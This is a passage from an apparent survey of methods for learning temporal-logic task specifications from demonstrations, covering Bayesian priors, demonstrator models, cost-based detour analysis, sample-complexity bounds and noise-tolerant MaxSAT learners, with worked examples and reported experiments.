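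The prior includes each possible condition and each subtask with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Shah and colleagues offer three random procedures for ordering the subtasks. The first shuffles all the subtasks into a single sequence. The second shuffles them and then cuts the sequence after each subtask with probability 0.3, which gives separate chains with no required order between them. The third builds branching trees, in which a subtask must come before everything on its branches. With two subtasks, a plate and a bowl, the second procedure gives a probability of 0.35 to "plate first", 0.35 to "bowl first" and 0.30 to "any order".

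The likelihood favours strict formulas. Suppose that φ₁ has N₁ clauses and φ₂ has N₂. If a demonstration satisfies both, then

P(demonstration | φ₁) / P(demonstration | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂.

The reasoning is that N clauses can be true or false in 2^N combinations, and only one of these makes them all true. The more clauses a formula has, the less likely a run is to satisfy it by luck. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a follow-up paper, uses the term "size principle" for the idea that the more restrictive of two hypotheses that fit the data has the greater likelihood. If the demonstration violates φ₂, a small number ε replaces 2^N₂.

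Each demonstration that satisfies a formula therefore doubles its odds once for every extra clause. If the plate comes before the bowl in five demonstrations, the odds of "plate first" against "any order" rise from 0.35:0.30 to about 37:1. That is reasonable if the order matters, but the odds would rise just as much if five people happened to put the plate down first. A table with eight pieces has 28 pairs. If 25 of them had no required order and people placed each pair either way equally often, one or two would still come out in the same order in all five demonstrations.

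Shah and colleagues tested the method on exactly this kind of task, and a longer version of the work, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, gives the details. Six people set a dinner table 71 times in all, while a motion-capture system tracked eight pieces of tableware and the people's wrists. The pieces they needed depended on the food. The true specification had three parts:

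- the wrists never come too close to a centrepiece;
- every piece that the meal requires ends up in its place;
- the large plate comes before the small plate, which comes before the bowl.

With the chain prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula wrongly required the fork to come before the spoon, an order that all but four demonstrations followed. Because ε isn't zero, a few violations don't rule a formula out, so a common habit could end up in the formula as a requirement.

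The researchers report a similarity of more than 90% between the learned and true specifications. They measure it by dividing the number of clauses the two formulas share by the number that appear in either. The true formula has 12 clauses (one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the order, since the large plate must also come before the bowl). With the false rule about the fork, the learned formula has 13, so it scores 12/13, or 92%. A formula can therefore score above 90% and still contain a rule that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues point out that extra ordering rules don't make a robot behave incorrectly, and a robot that always places the fork first does set the table properly. But if the formula were used to check other people's work, four of the correct demonstrations it was learned from would fail.

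Simulations support the preference for strict formulas. In them, an agent had to visit several points while avoiding threats. When Shah and colleagues replaced the likelihood with one that ignores the number of clauses, more of the probability went to simple formulas that fitted every demonstration but captured little of the task. They also compared priors on a task with four points in a fixed order. After a few demonstrations, the tree prior was closer than the chain prior to the true specification. By 30, the chain prior had recovered the exact specification, while the tree prior still missed some of the required orders. A user who doesn't know the task can't easily tell which prior suits it.

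A learner can handle such doubts by keeping several formulas. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) considers a learner that has only seen people place the dishes before the cutlery, which could be a coincidence or a social convention. The learner should account for both possibilities when it acts. This is easy here because placing the dishes first satisfies both formulas. Reading the result is harder, since a person gets a list of weighted formulas and has to work out how the formulas differ.

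### Demonstrations with an explanation

A teacher can often settle such questions by describing the rule in a sentence. Janaka, a tool by Gupta and colleagues, gives a language model (ChatGPT-4 in the reported experiments) good traces and an English description of the rule, and prompts it for five formulas. It then scores each formula's "fitness" to the traces, a graded measure similar to robustness. If no formula scores high enough, the tool takes the best ones and replaces randomly chosen parts with gaps. An optimiser fills the gaps to maximise fitness, with the aim of finding a formula that all the traces satisfy.

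For example, the researchers described an app in which a user who logs in (p) stays logged in (q) until the session expires (r) or they log out (s). They intended the formula G(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))). The language model proposed F(p → X(q U (r ∨ s))), which rules out almost nothing because any step at which nobody logs in makes it true. Janaka changed it to G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s))). The manual grade for how well the formula expresses the intended rule rose from 0.75 to 4.25 on a five-point scale. However, the new formula is too strict. After the first login, every later step must show a logged-in user, a log-out or an expired session, so the app can never be idle again.

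Gupta and colleagues ran 17 such case studies. They judged the final formula sufficient to express the intended rule in 16 and found that the repair step had improved the language model's formula in 12. They also tested the method with parts removed. The language model produced almost nothing useful from the traces alone, and the optimiser found no useful formula within the time limit when it started from an empty template. Adding traces to the description improved the language model's formulas in ten cases and made no difference in three. Most of the information seems to come from the description, but the researchers wrote each description themselves from the formula they wanted to recover. A real user's description would probably be vaguer.

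A better fit to the traces can also make a formula worse. In one case study, opening a window (a) or a door (b) starts motion detection (c), which continues until the system identifies an intruder (d) and eventually sounds an alarm (e). The intended formula was G((a ∨ b) → X(c U (d ∧ F e))). The language model's version had G c in place of c, and not all the traces satisfied it. The repair step produced

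G((a ∨ b) → F(G c ∨ (d ∧ F e))).

All the traces satisfy this formula. Its fitness rose from 1.72 to 4.97, but its grade fell from 3.75 to 2.50. On a finite trace, the system can now meet the requirement just by having motion detection on at the last step, with no intruder and no alarm.

With a different fitness measure, the repair step returned G((a ∨ b) → F(G c → (d ∧ F e))) for the same task, and this formula received the top grade of 5. But it is true of any run where motion detection is off at some point after each opening, because G c is then false and the if-then statement holds automatically. A system that never switched motion detection on would pass. The count of 16 successes out of 17 depends on grades like this one, so it may be too high.

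Roy and Huang's recent method uses explanations more cautiously. Their learner queries a teacher, for example about whether a run lacks something required. If the teacher answers that the robot should deliver the object after a pickup, the learner translates this into G(pickup → F deliver) and tries formulas consistent with it first. In their example, this hint reduced the number of runs the teacher had to label from 20 to 16. In tests on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher, correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%. Roy and Huang also found that a wrong hint never kept the learner from finding the right formula, as long as the hint only changed the order of the search. This protection depends on the teacher labelling some runs as bad, so it isn't available to someone who has only successful demonstrations.

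## Inferring the task from a model of the demonstrator

The methods in the previous section use which traces a formula accepts but ignore the demonstrator's effort, which can also be informative. Suppose the delivery robot starts at position 0 in a corridor, the customer's door is at position 2 and the parcel is at position 5. The demonstrator drives to 5, picks up the parcel and comes back to 2, a trip of 8 units. If the order didn't matter, the robot could have performed the delivery action on the way to the parcel and finished after 5 units. A demonstrator who prefers short routes must have had a reason to travel the other 3, and the obvious reason is that the pickup has to come first.

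If the parcel were at 2 and the customer at 5, the shortest trip would be the same with or without a rule about order. The demonstration would then satisfy the rule but provide no evidence for it.

To reason like this, a learner needs a model of the environment, which lists the available actions and where they lead, and an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions. Inverse reinforcement learning also needs both, but infers a reward function instead of a formula.

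### Rewards and formulas

Inverse reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards of the states along a run and looks for rewards that make the demonstrations nearly optimal. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that every run is optimal if every state has a reward of zero. Zero reward everywhere is therefore a trivial solution, like the formula "true".

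Such rewards can capture the order of events only if the state records the relevant history. In inverse reinforcement learning the task is unknown, so nobody can be sure which facts to record. Recording the whole history makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Learned rewards can also fail when the surroundings change. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, learned a reward from a robot that reaches a charging tile without touching lava. A robot that maximised this reward avoided the lava in the original grid, but went through the lava after the researchers removed one charging tile.

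This happens because rewards trade off against each other. Suppose charging has a reward of 10, lava carries a penalty of 2, and each step of delay multiplies both by 0.69, the discount factor in their example. A safe six-step route is then worth 10 × 0.69⁶, or about 1.1, while a three-step route that crosses lava on the second step is worth about 2.3. A larger penalty would fix this case, but the original grid gave no way to tell how large it had to be. The formula G ¬lava ∧ F charge rules out the lava route whatever the distances. It can also be joined to a second learned rule with "and", whereas the effect of adding two rewards depends on their scales.

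Formulas have the opposite weakness, since they divide runs into acceptable and unacceptable but cannot rank the acceptable ones. A formula therefore cannot directly express "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that a pass-or-fail goal can sometimes produce the same behaviour. For example, a runner who risks losing at every step has a reason to hurry even if the goal is only "win the race". This doesn't help with ordinary preferences, such as a smooth ride over a bumpy one. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes a middle course. It considers possible constraints (states, actions or features that the demonstrator must avoid) and ranks them by how likely they are.

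### Counting the steps that break the rule

Requiring every demonstration to satisfy the formula is too strict if the demonstrator sometimes fails. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore measure how badly a run breaks a formula. Their violation cost is the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to delete for the rest of the run to satisfy the formula:

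Viol(run) = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the deleted steps t.

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes early violations count more. With γ = 0.9, a run that violates G p only at steps 2 and 5 receives a penalty of 0.9² + 0.9⁵, or 1.40. A run in which p is never true receives the maximum penalty, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A low cost alone is weak evidence for a formula, because the formula "true" has zero cost on every run. The learner therefore subtracts the cost that random actions would incur in the same environment. "True" then scores zero, and a formula scores well (far below zero) if the demonstrator respects it and random behaviour doesn't. LTL here describes infinite runs, so the learner assumes that the demonstrator acts randomly after the recording ends. A genetic algorithm then generates formulas and keeps those that no other formula beats on both score and size.

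Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this in two small simulated worlds. They ran the search 20 times in each and considered only formulas that begin with G. The first world, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and "notry" never does. The demonstrator wants to satisfy G good and always chooses "try", but only one of the 33 recorded states is good.

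The demonstrator's actions reveal the goal better than the results do when success is rare. The first version of the learner scored the recorded states. It returned G false, which no run can satisfy, in 18 of the 20 searches and G good in the other two, and the two formulas had nearly the same score. A second version inferred from the recorded actions how the demonstrator chooses, then calculated the expected violation cost of choosing that way. It returned G good in all 20 searches.

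In the second world, CleaningWorld, a robot vacuums a room with five units of dirt and has to recharge its battery. The intended formula was G((X vacuum) U clean), "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". None of the 20 searches returned it among their best results. They all returned G clean and G F clean, whichever way the learner scored the runs. G F clean is shorter than the intended formula and scored better. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they lead to identical runs. That is true as long as vacuuming is the only way to clean. A robot with a mop could use it under G clean but not under the intended formula.

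The learned formulas need careful reading, because G clean ("the room is always clean") is false in every demonstration. The room is still dirty at the end of each recording. The formula reasonably describes what the robot is working towards, but a verifier that used it to check the recordings would reject them all.

The environment model also helps in CleaningWorld. The robot docks twice in each demonstration, so a learner that saw only the traces might infer that docking is required. But the model includes the battery, so the goal of cleaning the room is enough to explain the docking.

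The method is slow. With the action-based score, one search in a world with 77 states took about nine hours on average. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that inverse reinforcement learning might easily recover a suitable reward in both worlds, and probably faster. Formulas should have the advantage on tasks that need a memory of the past, but neither task here needs one.

### Doing better than chance

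Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turn the comparison with random behaviour into a probability. Let a be the share of runs in which the demonstrator satisfies a formula, and r the share in which random actions would satisfy it. Following the principle of maximum entropy, they assume nothing about the demonstrator beyond the success rate a. Each run that satisfies the formula is then a/r times as likely as under random actions, and each run that violates it is (1 − a)/(1 − r) times as likely.

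For n demonstrations, with a estimated from the demonstrations themselves, the logarithm of the formula's score is approximately

n × [a ln(a/r) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − r))].

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two success rates, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The table lists the score for ten demonstrations.

| Demonstrations that satisfy the formula | Random success rate r | Log score |
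|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1 (the formula "true") | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.01 | 46 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.01 | 38 |

One failure in ten demonstrations lowers the score from 46 to 38, still far above the 6.9 of an easy formula that all ten satisfy. A formula that all ten satisfy would score above 38 only if its random success rate were below about 2.2%. The learner can therefore keep a demanding formula despite an occasional failure, without anyone labelling the failed run.

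The KL divergence is the same for a formula and its negation, so a formula that every demonstration violates could also score 46. To prevent this, the researchers assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance and rule out any formula for which a is below r.

Shah and colleagues' likelihood also favors formulas that are hard to satisfy by chance, but it credits every extra clause equally. Here the credit depends on the environment. If the nearest lava is far away, random actions will usually avoid it, so a demonstration that avoids it provides almost no evidence for G ¬lava.

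The researchers tested the method on a robot that already knew it had to recharge and avoid lava. A person gave five demonstrations of a further rule, that a robot that has been in water must dry off before it recharges. The learner chose among 930 candidate formulas and returned

H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)).

Yellow tiles are for charging, blue tiles are water and brown tiles are for drying. The operators refer to the past. H means "at every step so far", P means "at some step so far" and S means "since". The formula means that whenever the robot is at a charging tile after having been in water, it has stayed out of water since it last dried off, which is exactly the intended rule.

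Calculating r is the slow part, taking 0.4 seconds per formula on average. If two formulas accept the same demonstrations and one is stricter, the stricter one always scores at least as well. The search uses this fact to skip most candidates, so it calculated r for only 172 of the 930 formulas, and the whole run took about 95 seconds. But the researchers chose the grammar that generated the 930 formulas, so the experiment shows that the score can pick the right rule from a list that contains it.

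### When actions can fail

The 2017 model has a flaw when the environment is unpredictable. It assigns a higher probability to successful runs as a whole, including the parts that depend on chance, as if the demonstrator could influence them.

Suppose a robot has one action left. Action A succeeds 90% of the time and action B 50% of the time, and the model multiplies the probability of success by e³, about 20. This changes the odds of success after action B from 1:1 to 20:1, so the model predicts success 95% of the time instead of 50%. Because B now looks almost as good as A, the model predicts that the robot will choose A only 63% of the time.

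Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replace this with a "causal" version, in which the demonstrator's choices can depend on the past but not on luck that hasn't happened yet. The learner works backwards from the end of the run:

- A finished run is worth θ if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.
- The value Q of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes.
- The demonstrator chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q.
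- The value of a situation is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over the available actions.

With θ = 3, action A has a value of 2.7 and B has a value of 1.5, so the model predicts that the demonstrator will choose A 77% of the time. B's chance of success remains 50%. A larger θ describes a more reliable demonstrator, and the learner adjusts θ until the predicted success rate matches the observed one.

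A naive version of this calculation follows every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. The researchers use binary decision diagrams, which store yes-or-no functions compactly, to merge histories that leave the same possibilities open. For a given environment and formula, the diagram then grows at most linearly with the length of the run.

They tested the method on six unlabelled demonstrations from a version of the water and lava task in which the robot slips to the left once in 32 moves. In one demonstration, the robot kept slipping and could not dry off in time. The table shows the log likelihood of the demonstrations under each formula compared with "true", which stands for random behaviour.

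| Candidate | Log likelihood relative to "true" |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task scores highest by a wide margin, despite the failed run. The evidence for one part of a task can also depend on the other parts. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the score by 1, but adding it to "recharge and don't recharge while wet" raises it by 12. Judging each rule separately would have been misleading, because two of the three correct rules score worse than random behaviour on their own.

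The researchers also tried to infer a task from a single failed run, in which a robot slipped off its intended path. Under the causal model, the correct formula was more than three times as likely as "true" or either of two partial formulas. The older model ranked it last. For this test, the researchers assumed that the demonstrator normally succeeds 90% of the time, which one failed run cannot establish.

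Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open how to choose the candidates and their prior probabilities. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) addresses the choice of candidates. Its method uses the demonstrator model to guess labelled examples that would help explain the demonstrations, then passes them to an ordinary learner that needs good and bad traces. The learner produces a new candidate, which the method uses to guess new examples, and the process repeats. This lets the method explore a space too large to list, such as all state machines over a given vocabulary. It still needs a planner that can calculate the model's predictions, and the researchers name faster planners and larger vocabularies as future work.

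### Finding regions from the cost of a detour

These methods all start from predefined propositions. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) also learn where in space a proposition is true. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a cost, such as path length, while satisfying the formula. *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) adds proofs and a test on a real robot arm.

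The method locates the regions using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe a solution that small changes cannot improve without breaking a constraint. Suppose a robot moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0) in two steps, and the cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. The midpoint with the lowest cost is (2, 0), which gives a cost of 8. The demonstrator instead goes through (2, 1), which gives a cost of 10.

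When the midpoint is at height y, the cost changes at a rate of 4y as the midpoint moves up. At y = 1 the rate is 4, so a slightly lower midpoint would have reduced the cost. Under the KKT conditions, some constraint must exactly offset this rate, and a constraint can do so only if the path is right at its limit. If the task is to visit a rectangular region, the region's lower edge must therefore be at y = 1. The left and right edges remain unknown because x = 2 already minimizes the cost horizontally, so no constraint is needed to explain that position.

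An obstacle with its upper edge at y = 1 would also explain the bend. The learner can't tell from the path alone whether the robot was reaching for one thing or avoiding another, so it needs the formula's structure or more demonstrations.

Since many regions usually fit, the method can also report what they have in common. In this example, every possible region contains the point (2, 1) and none contains a point below y = 1. A robot that has to visit the region can therefore be sure of doing so by going through (2, 1). Chou and colleagues prove that such conclusions are correct if the formula's structure and the cost function are known and small changes could not have improved the demonstrations.

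They compared this with TeLEx, which looks for thresholds that the data barely satisfy. On a path that bends to visit a region, TeLEx returned different regions on different runs, all of which fit the data tightly. The KKT method recovered the right one because it accounted for why the path bends. They designed this small problem to show the difference between the methods, so it doesn't measure how often that difference matters.

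### Finding the structure with cheaper runs

The second part of the method searches for a formula that explains every detour in the demonstration. It proposes formulas in order of size, using an encoding adapted from Neider and Gavran's. For each formula, a planner looks for a run that satisfies it with less effort than the demonstration. If such a run exists, the formula must be missing part of the task, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken the easier run. The search adds that run as a negative example and continues.

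In the corridor from the start of this section, the learner might propose F p ∧ F d, which requires a pickup and a delivery in any order. The planner finds the 5-unit trip, which is shorter than the 8-unit demonstration. That trip becomes a negative example, which rules out F p ∧ F d but not a formula that requires the pickup first.

Human demonstrators are rarely optimal, so the user sets a tolerance δ. A run counts against a formula only if its cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.1, the limit in the corridor is 7.3, so the trip of 5 units still counts. With δ = 0.7, the limit is 4.7, so the trip no longer counts and the learner would accept the formula without the rule about order. A larger δ allows for clumsier demonstrations, but it also makes the learner miss rules that add little to the cost of a run.

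Chou and colleagues prove that, for a known cost function, the search returns a shortest formula that all the demonstrations satisfy and under which they are optimal (up to the tolerance), if such a formula exists. The proof assumes that the planner never misses a lower-cost run, that small changes cannot improve the demonstrations, and that the search can represent the true regions and formula. Their experiments used a faster planner that can miss lower-cost runs. Even when the assumptions hold, the formula may not be the intended one, because several formulas can make the same demonstrations optimal.

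For example, in one of their simulations, a robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal, in that order. From one demonstration, the learner missed the rule that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the best route was the same with or without that rule. The learner recovered the whole task after a second demonstration on a different floor plan, where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine.

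### Results on arms and a quadrotor

In a simulated kitchen, a seven-joint arm had to press a tap button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup upright once it had been grasped. The learner had two human demonstrations from virtual reality, rough positions for the regions and a tolerance of 0.7. It found the intended formula on its third attempt, and each attempt took about 30 minutes. The first formula allowed the button and the cup in either order and, as written, required the upright pose only from the customer onwards. The researchers' English version of that formula requires the pose from the cup onwards, which is another mismatch between a formula and its translation.

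Both demonstrations also passed through an irrelevant region where the robot could have handed over the cup, but the learned formula omits it. A learner that searched only for what the traces have in common might have made the region a requirement. Passing through it took no extra effort, however, so the formula didn't need to account for it.

The quadrotor experiment, also simulated, was a surveillance task with three regions to visit and a building to avoid. From one demonstration, the learner classified the building as a region to visit and one of the regions as an obstacle. With two demonstrations it found the right structure, and with four it also recovered the exact regions and the weights in the cost function, in 44 minutes. The test was favourable to the learner because these demonstrations minimised a cost of the form it assumed.

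The real arm's task was to put a can of soup in a box, deliver the box upright, and then deliver a packet of crackers. Given one demonstration in virtual reality, the learner rejected 13 formulas and returned the intended one after five minutes. The arm then carried out the task in a room with a different layout. Nine of the 15 propositions were about irrelevant objects, and the learner ignored all nine.

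However, to save time, the researchers limited the search in advance to four "ands", four copies of a special operator for "whenever y holds, x holds too, and y eventually happens", one ordering operator and one "eventually". The intended formula uses all of these except the "eventually". Someone who didn't know the formula would have had to allow for more combinations, and the search would probably have taken longer.

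### When the demonstrator doesn't fit the model

All these methods assume that the demonstrator's behaviour has a reason that the model can represent. They respond differently when it doesn't.

Occasional clumsiness least affects the methods that use success rates, as the small drop from 46 to 38 shows. The KKT step is more sensitive. If the demonstrator's hand shakes and the midpoint lands at (2, 1.3), the learner places the edge of the region at 1.3 and wrongly concludes that everything below it is outside. Chou and colleagues can relax the KKT conditions for imperfect demonstrations, but they warn that very poor ones may still give the wrong regions. The formula's structure is less sensitive, because a small error in cost seldom changes which formulas a lower-cost run rules out.

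Habits are harder to deal with because they are consistent. Suppose a building has two doors and the demonstrator always takes the north one, although either would do. Random actions result in a delivery 10% of the time and a delivery through the north door 5% of the time. After ten demonstrations, the maximum-entropy score is 23 for "deliver" and 30 for "deliver through the north door". The odds in favour of the unnecessary rule are 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one.

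The cost-based search handles this case better if both routes are equally long. Dropping the rule about the door doesn't allow a lower-cost run, so the shortest formula leaves it out. For the same reason, the search would miss a real rule about the north door. If the route through the north door is longer, the search treats the habit as a requirement, unless the detour is within the tolerance.

Repeating the demonstration may not reveal an inefficiency that every run shares. Chou and colleagues suggest estimating the tolerance from the spread of costs over repeated demonstrations. In their test, 25 noisy versions of one path gave an estimate of 0.008, close to the true value of 0.007. But if all 25 runs had included the same needless detour, the lowest cost among them would have included it too. The estimated tolerance would have been close to zero, and the learner would have inferred with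 high confidence that the detour was necessary.

An unrecorded goal has a similar effect. If the model left out the cleaning robot's battery, the robot's trips to the dock would look like part of the task. If a delivery driver goes around a wet floor that no proposition describes, the learner has to explain the detour using what it can represent, perhaps with a rule that the robot must visit the kitchen next door. When no formula in the language explains the detour, the cost-based search keeps trying larger ones, and a search that never finishes is at least a warning. A large vocabulary makes that warning less likely, because some combination of irrelevant facts will probably fit the detour.

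Changing the surroundings is a better test than repeating the demonstration. If someone moves the parcel so that the south door is clearly quicker and the demonstrator switches to it, using the north door was only a habit. If the demonstrator still takes the longer way, a rule is more likely, though a stubborn habit or an unrecorded reason could produce the same behavior.

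## Overfitting and faulty data

A learned formula can fit every recorded run and still be wrong about the next one. It may have memorised the recorded runs and describe little else. It may capture something that all the recorded runs happen to share but the task doesn't require. It may also fit an error in the data, such as a wrong label or a step that a sensor recorded incorrectly. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

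### Memorising the sample

In the extreme case, an overfitted formula just lists the differences between good and bad traces, and its size can grow with the length of the longest trace times the square of the number of traces. Milder overfitted formulas also keep growing as new traces arrive, mostly by adding strings of X and alternatives joined by "or", whereas a formula that expresses the rule stops growing.

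The usual protection against overfitting is a limit on formula size. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), which learns from probabilistic models of whole systems instead of traces, lists preventing overfitting as one of three reasons for its limit. The limit works because there are relatively few small formulas, so a bad one is unlikely to fit many traces by chance.

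We can make this precise. Suppose a formula is wrong about more than a share ε of the traces from some source. The probability that it classifies m random traces correctly is then at most (1 − ε)^m. If the learner chooses from M formulas, the probability that any such bad formula fits the whole sample is at most M(1 − ε)^m. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a formula that fits all m traces has an error rate of at most

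(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With three propositions and a size limit of eight, Roy and Huang's program generated up to 5.1 million formulas. For that many candidates and δ = 0.05, a learner needs about 370 random traces to guarantee an error rate of 5% or less. Raising the size limit by one multiplied the number of formulas by roughly seven to ten in their experiments, so the learner would need 40 to 45 more traces. With only 40 traces and the original limit of eight, the learner can guarantee only an error rate of 46% or less, which is hardly better than guessing. The actual error may be much lower, since the bound allows for the worst case.

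Testing a finished formula on held-out traces takes far less data. There is only one formula to test, so the ln M term drops out of the bound. Roy and Huang prove that if a formula agrees with P fresh random traces, its error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/P, again with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, sixty traces are enough to bound the error rate at 5%. The formula has to be fixed before the tests begin, so anyone who revises it after a failed test needs new traces.

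Bounds of this kind are rare for temporal logic, and some concern problems other than learning a formula from traces. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) gives a bound for a method that makes predictions about formulas. Its sample consists of formulas, so the bound doesn't show how many traces it takes to learn a formula.

### Coincidences

Preferring small formulas does not prevent a learner from fitting coincidences, because a coincidence is often simpler than the rule. Kouteili and colleagues describe a developer who hopes to learn G(a → F b), "every a leads to a b", but gets a ∨ ¬b, which concerns only the first step of each run. That formula has size four and the intended one has size five, so a search for the smallest formula stops before reaching the intended one.

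More traces from the same source will probably remove a coincidence caused by a small sample, but not one that every run from that source shares, such as the fixed first line in Zhang and colleagues' two-process program.

Held-out traces from the same source have the same weakness. This is how the formula for ship tracks could have zero test error and still miss a late turn towards the island. Any formula that relies on a feature shared by all the runs will pass every test, however many there are.

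Roy and Huang's experiments show how much the source of the tests matters. They tested formulas from a version of their learner that sometimes stops too early. When traces could be any sequence of events, 44 of the 400 learned formulas were wrong. Thirty random tests exposed 38 of them, and 60 exposed all 44.

They then used four simulated worlds, where the test runs came from an agent that chose its actions at random for about ten steps. Of the 320 formulas, 135 were wrong. Running 60 tests exposed only three of the wrong formulas, and running 300 exposed only 21: all 15 in a world with a locked door, 6 of 105 in an office, and none of 15 in a taxi world.

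These formulas were wrong because the search stopped early. The tests missed the errors, as they miss coincidences, because runs on which the formula and the rule disagree were too rare in the source. Each undetected formula misclassified at most 0.2% of random runs. At a rate of 0.2%, 60 tests have about an 11% chance of finding a mistake, and a 95% chance would take about 1,500 tests. For example, one office task is to fetch coffee and then go to the office. An agent that wanders at random for ten steps will seldom do this, so even a formula that rejects every run would pass almost every test.

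Some mistakes in a learned formula can't be detected from any run of the system. In the taxi world, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is picked up and later delivered" agree on all runs because the simulator allows a delivery only after a pickup. The two formulas could differ in another system, such as one where a driver can report a delivery without having made a pickup.

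More varied environments help because they change what the runs have in common. In *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026), researchers learned specifications for games from at most 20 examples, built controllers from the specifications and had them play configurations that were not in the training data. The controllers won every game. This is better evidence than a high score on more traces from the old configurations, since a formula that relied on some peculiarity of those configurations would probably have lost. But it shows only that the formulas are good enough to win, and a formula that needlessly forbids some winning moves could also pass.

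### Wrong labels

Suppose someone labels a good log as bad. The true rule accepts this log, so a learner that fits every label must reject the true rule and look for a formula with an extra condition that excludes the log. The usual signs of this error are a larger formula and a longer search.

Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, let the learner misclassify some traces. They define the loss of a formula φ on a sample S as the share of traces it gets wrong:

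l(S, φ) = (number of traces in S that φ misclassifies) / |S|.

The user sets a tolerance κ, and the learner returns a smallest formula whose loss is at most κ. With 20 traces and κ = 0.1, the formula may misclassify up to two of them.

The method uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the hard constraints and maximizes the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. Here the hard constraints make sure that the formula is well formed and that the solver evaluates it correctly on each trace. Each trace also has a soft constraint, with weight 1/|S|, that the formula classifies the trace correctly. The total weight of the satisfied soft constraints is therefore 1 minus the loss. As in the SAT method, the learner increases the formula's size step by step, here until this weight reaches 1 − κ. Neider and Roy expect that almost all learners based on constraint solvers could tolerate errors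 in a similar way, if their solver allows it.

Gaglione and colleagues tested the method on 148 samples generated from common specification patterns, with a time limit of 900 seconds. They then flipped up to 5% of the labels in each sample and repeated the test.

| Learner | Time-outs, clean labels | Time-outs, flipped labels | Average size, clean | Average size, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, must fit every trace | 36 | 124 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
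| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 87 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 40 | 2.59 | 2.54 |
| Decision trees of small formulas, κ = 0.05 | 7 | 38 | 30.91 | 56.55 |

With flipped labels, the SAT learner's formulas were on average more than 50% larger, and it timed out on most samples. The MaxSAT formulas hardly changed in size. These averages are only a rough guide because each learner timed out on different samples. Gaglione and colleagues measured only running time and formula size, so the experiment doesn't show how often a learner recovered the pattern behind the sample.

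The decision trees finished most often, but the last column suggests that they overfitted to the errors. Their formulas averaged about 57 in size after the flips, although the largest pattern behind the samples has size 19.

Tolerance can also make the learner miss the true rule when every label is correct. Any formula smaller than the smallest consistent one misclassifies some correctly labelled traces, and those may be the important ones. Suppose a system should satisfy G(request → F grant), and we have 50 good logs, which all contain a grant, and 50 bad ones. 46 of the bad logs contain no grant. In the other four, the system grants an early request and ignores a later one. The formula F grant misclassifies only those four, a loss of 4%. Because F grant is smaller than the true rule and its loss is below κ = 0.05, the learner will treat the four failures as noise and stop before it reaches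 the true rule.

Unbalanced samples make this worse. Gaglione and colleagues give the example of one good trace and 99 bad ones, where the formula "false" has a loss of only 1%. When they choose the tests in their decision trees, they therefore give the good traces and the bad traces equal total weight, which raises the loss of "false" to 50%.

### Corrupted steps

A trace can have the right label and still contain a mistake, for example because a sensor failed for one step. A MaxSAT learner can ignore only the whole trace, not the single bad step. If most traces contain one bad step, it may have to ignore more traces than κ allows.

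Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, assume instead that each recorded trace differs from the original in at most k places, where a place is the value of one proposition at one step. The number of differing places is called the Hamming distance. The trace {a}{b} has five possible originals for k = 1: {a}{b} itself, {}{b}, {a,b}{b}, {a}{a,b} and {a}{}. A trace with five steps and three propositions has 16 possible originals for k = 1 and 121 for k = 2, and the solver has to evaluate the formula on all of them.

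For each recorded trace, the learner may select any of the possible originals. The hard constraints are that the formula must accept every selected original of a good trace and reject every selected original of a bad one. A soft constraint is that the learner selects at least one possible original for each trace, and the loss is the share of traces for which it selects none. As before, the learner looks for a smallest formula with a loss of at most κ.

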